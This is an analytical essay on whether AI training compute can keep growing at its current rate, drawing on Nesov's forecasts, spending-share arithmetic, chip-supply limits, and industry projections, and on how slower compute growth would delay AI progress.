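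In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) estimated how fast AI training systems were growing and what it would cost to continue that growth. GPT-4's training system had about 24,000 A100s in 2022, and OpenAI's site in Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in computing power in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. At the rate costs were rising, a system that stayed on this trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible, and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had crossed major new capability thresholds by then.

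Once spending stops growing, compute would grow only through improvements in compute per dollar, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. Each tenfold gain would then take almost seven years instead of less than two. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Nesov's figure for Abilene was accurate. The site reached 1.02 million H100e in November 2026, within the range for 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. But Nesov's trend implies a 2028 system with about 15 million H100e, three times as many as the largest site Epoch AI projects for that year. Unless developers link several sites, the slowdown in the largest training systems will begin before developers run out of money.

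In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, a reader argued that 1.4-fold was too low, because chip factories would keep expanding and Nvidia's profit margins would shrink. The reader and Nesov settled on about 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2045. Nesov expected a painful slump in the early 2030s, then faster growth from a lower level. Another reader pointed out that chip sales pay for the research that improves chips, so if spending levelled off, compute per dollar might improve more slowly too. Phone makers could fund some of that research, but probably not all of it.

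If compute per dollar rises 30% a year, world spending must grow 1.92-fold a year for additions to compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The table starts from spending of $1 trillion in 2026, with world output assumed to grow 5% a year in nominal terms.

| Year | Spending needed | Share of world output | Goldman Sachs' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2027 | $1.9 trillion | 1.6% | 1.3% |
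| 2028 | $3.7 trillion | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 2029 | $7.1 trillion | 5.5% | |
| 2030 | $13.7 trillion | 10% | |

This explains why so many forecasts of a slowdown fall between 2028 and 2030. Anyone who thinks the world would never spend more than 3% of its output on AI must expect the trend to break after 2028, and raising the limit to 10% adds only two years. The date therefore depends little on the limit, but a few years of much faster improvement in compute per dollar would delay it, because the same growth would cost less.

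Construction times are a separate reason growth may slow. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying existing chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. If investors wait to see the returns on one stage before paying for the next, longer stages slow growth. Epoch AI calculated that a $1 trillion cluster at OpenAI would be delayed from about 2030 to 2035.

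So far, investors have not waited. Anthropic and Google have each signed commitments worth roughly $900 billion, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI had extrapolated. The lead times are real, but companies can order for several stages at once as long as lenders and shareholders let them. Investors would be more likely to wait after a fall in share prices like the one in November.

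Developers could also run short of training data. Nesov estimates that the kind of model best suited to the 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion tokens of text, far more than exists on the public web. Epoch AI put the usable supply in 2030 at between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens, counting images, video and repeated use. Scarce data would weaken the case for very large training runs but would have little effect on demand for chips that run models for users.

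### Whether AI could pay for its own expansion

The usual reply is that AI will make the world richer and so raise the limit on investment. Aschenbrenner notes that white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so revenue from a system that did even part of their work could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. If AI greatly sped up economic growth, annual investment of more than $10 trillion would become plausible. China has invested over 40% of its GDP for two decades, so a fast-growing economy can sustain a high rate of investment.

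For this to keep compute on its present path, customers must first pay enough for AI. Revenue has grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Aschenbrenner expected a company like Google or Microsoft to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about 2026. The revenue premise is therefore plausible, though spending of $13.7 trillion in 2030 would require far more revenue than this.

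The premise about economic growth is much harder to meet. If AI raised the growth of world output to 20% a year from 2027, several times faster than today, spending on the 2.5-fold path would take 6% of output in 2030 instead of 10%. Without the faster growth, spending would have reached about that share in 2029, so the faster growth would extend the trend by about a year. Once AI's share of output stopped rising, the economy would have to grow 92% a year to keep additions on trend.

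Faster economic growth would still make compute grow faster after the current trend broke. If spending stayed at a fixed share of output, additions to compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year in an economy growing 5% a year, and almost 1.6-fold in one growing 20%. AI-driven economic growth therefore supports a continuing expansion, but not at the present rate.

Automation could instead make chips and data centres cheaper or quicker to build. This version of the reply is more promising, because the limit on spending matters less if each dollar buys more. But even Dean, writing for a scenario with superhuman AI researchers in 2027, expected automated chip design to raise the efficiency of the average new chip that year only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Dean also expected a wafer shortage to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Robots might build factories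 faster, but someone would first have to build the robots, and lithography equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Large effects before 2030 are possible but would need automation to spread through heavy industry very quickly.

### Forecasts to 2030

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, works back from chip-making equipment. It projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. The path follows a newer forecast by the AI Futures Project, which Europe 2031 gives as 300 GW in 2030. The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast was 435 GW.

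Production is limited by the lithography machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Europe 2031 projects about 700 of these machines by 2031, enough to make 780–870 GW of AI hardware from 2026 onward if they made nothing else. The forecast would need about 40% of that capacity. AI used only about 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, so phone and PC makers would have to give up a lot of capacity, or AI companies would have to outbid them for it.

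The market research firm IDC (2026) expects spending on AI infrastructure to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to $1.08 trillion in 2029 and $1.21 trillion in 2030, so growth in 2030 is only 12%. S&P Global (2026) expects revenue from inference hardware to grow 39% a year between 2025 and 2030, compared with 21% for training hardware, and to overtake training revenue in 2027.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of 2027, its capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025. OpenAI's spending projections, which run to 2030, show slower growth from about 2028.

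The table shows the wider forecasts converted into growth in compute, assuming that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year and that the average chip in use becomes 40% more efficient.

| Forecast | Period | Yearly growth of compute | Assumption that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025–2030 | 1.4-fold (additions) | AI's share of data-centre spending peaks in 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026–2028 | 1.7-fold (additions) | AI investment almost stops rising as a share of output in 2028 |
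| IDC | 2025–2030 | 1.7-fold (additions) | Spending growth fades to 12% by 2030 |
| S&P Global | 2025–2030 | 1.7-fold (additions) | Inference spending grows steadily and training spending more slowly |
| IEA base case | 2025–2030 | 1.7-fold (stock) | Server shipments reach only about 20 GW a year |
| AI Futures Project | 2026–2030 | 2.2-fold (stock) | Chip-making equipment is the limit, rather than money |
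| Aschenbrenner | 2024–2030 | 2.6-fold (additions) | Revenue justifies $8 trillion of investment in 2030 |

In every forecast in the table, including Omdia's, compute grows. The forecasts differ mainly in how much money investors provide. The banks, market researchers and IEA all assume, in some form, that spending will grow by about a third a year or less, and their results are almost the same. The AI Futures Project and Aschenbrenner assume that buyers will pay for whatever the industry can make.

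The forecasts of average growth of 1.7-fold a year from 2025 imply a sharper slowdown than the average suggests. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, growth would have to slow to about 1.5-fold a year afterwards to match it. That rate may be too low for 2027. IDC's measure of spending had risen just 33% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October. Goldman Sachs also wrote in August, before chip rents and share prices fell, that the usual forecasts for 2027 were too low and that its leading indicators of AI spending were near their highest levels since 2022.

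### What slower growth would do to AI progress

Whether compute grows 1.7-fold or 2.5-fold a year could change the dates of major advances by years. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the constant that ties growth in AI agents' time horizon (the length of task they can complete) to growth in compute has two parts:

*c* = γ × (1 + λ/β).

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. The ratio λ/β measures how much algorithms improve when compute for experiments grows, where λ is the benefit of more experiments and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, steady algorithmic progress needs steadily growing compute. A slowdown in compute growth therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

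OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so *c* is close to 1 and the horizon doubles about as often as compute does. If research compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the horizon would double every nine months. With 1.7-fold growth it would double every 16 months, and with Nesov's 1.4-fold growth about every 25 months. These figures apply to a developer's research compute, which can grow faster or slower than the world's total.

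Delays are longer for harder goals. Under OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues found a four-year delay for month-long tasks at a 50% success rate and a seven-year delay at 80%. Models reach any given horizon later at 80% reliability, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after compute growth slows.

Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version of their model that adds research labour. Suppose that training compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and that compute and labour matter equally in research. If compute growth halved but effective labour kept growing at the old rate because AI systems did more of the work, progress would slow to about 63% of its former rate instead of 50%. If AI labour grew faster than that, the slowdown would be smaller, as in the forecast in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

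A slowdown would also take time to appear. A reader of Nesov's post guessed that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if developers stopped adding compute and staff, but Whitfill and colleagues expect half of the change to come within months. Developers could also enlarge training runs without buying chips. If GPT-6 Astra used 5% of a year's compute, a run that used 50% would be ten times as large, though it would leave less compute for experiments and paying users.

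Nesov's newer posts describe a slowdown that has already begun. In 2026 the largest models were trained with about 10²⁷ operations, a quarter of what Nesov had expected a year earlier. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* now forecasts about 2 × 10²⁹ by 2031, close to what the earlier post implied, so growth would be slower at first but last longer. Model size, measured by the number of adjustable values, grew about tenfold between 2025 and 2026. Nesov expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that four, ending in 2032.
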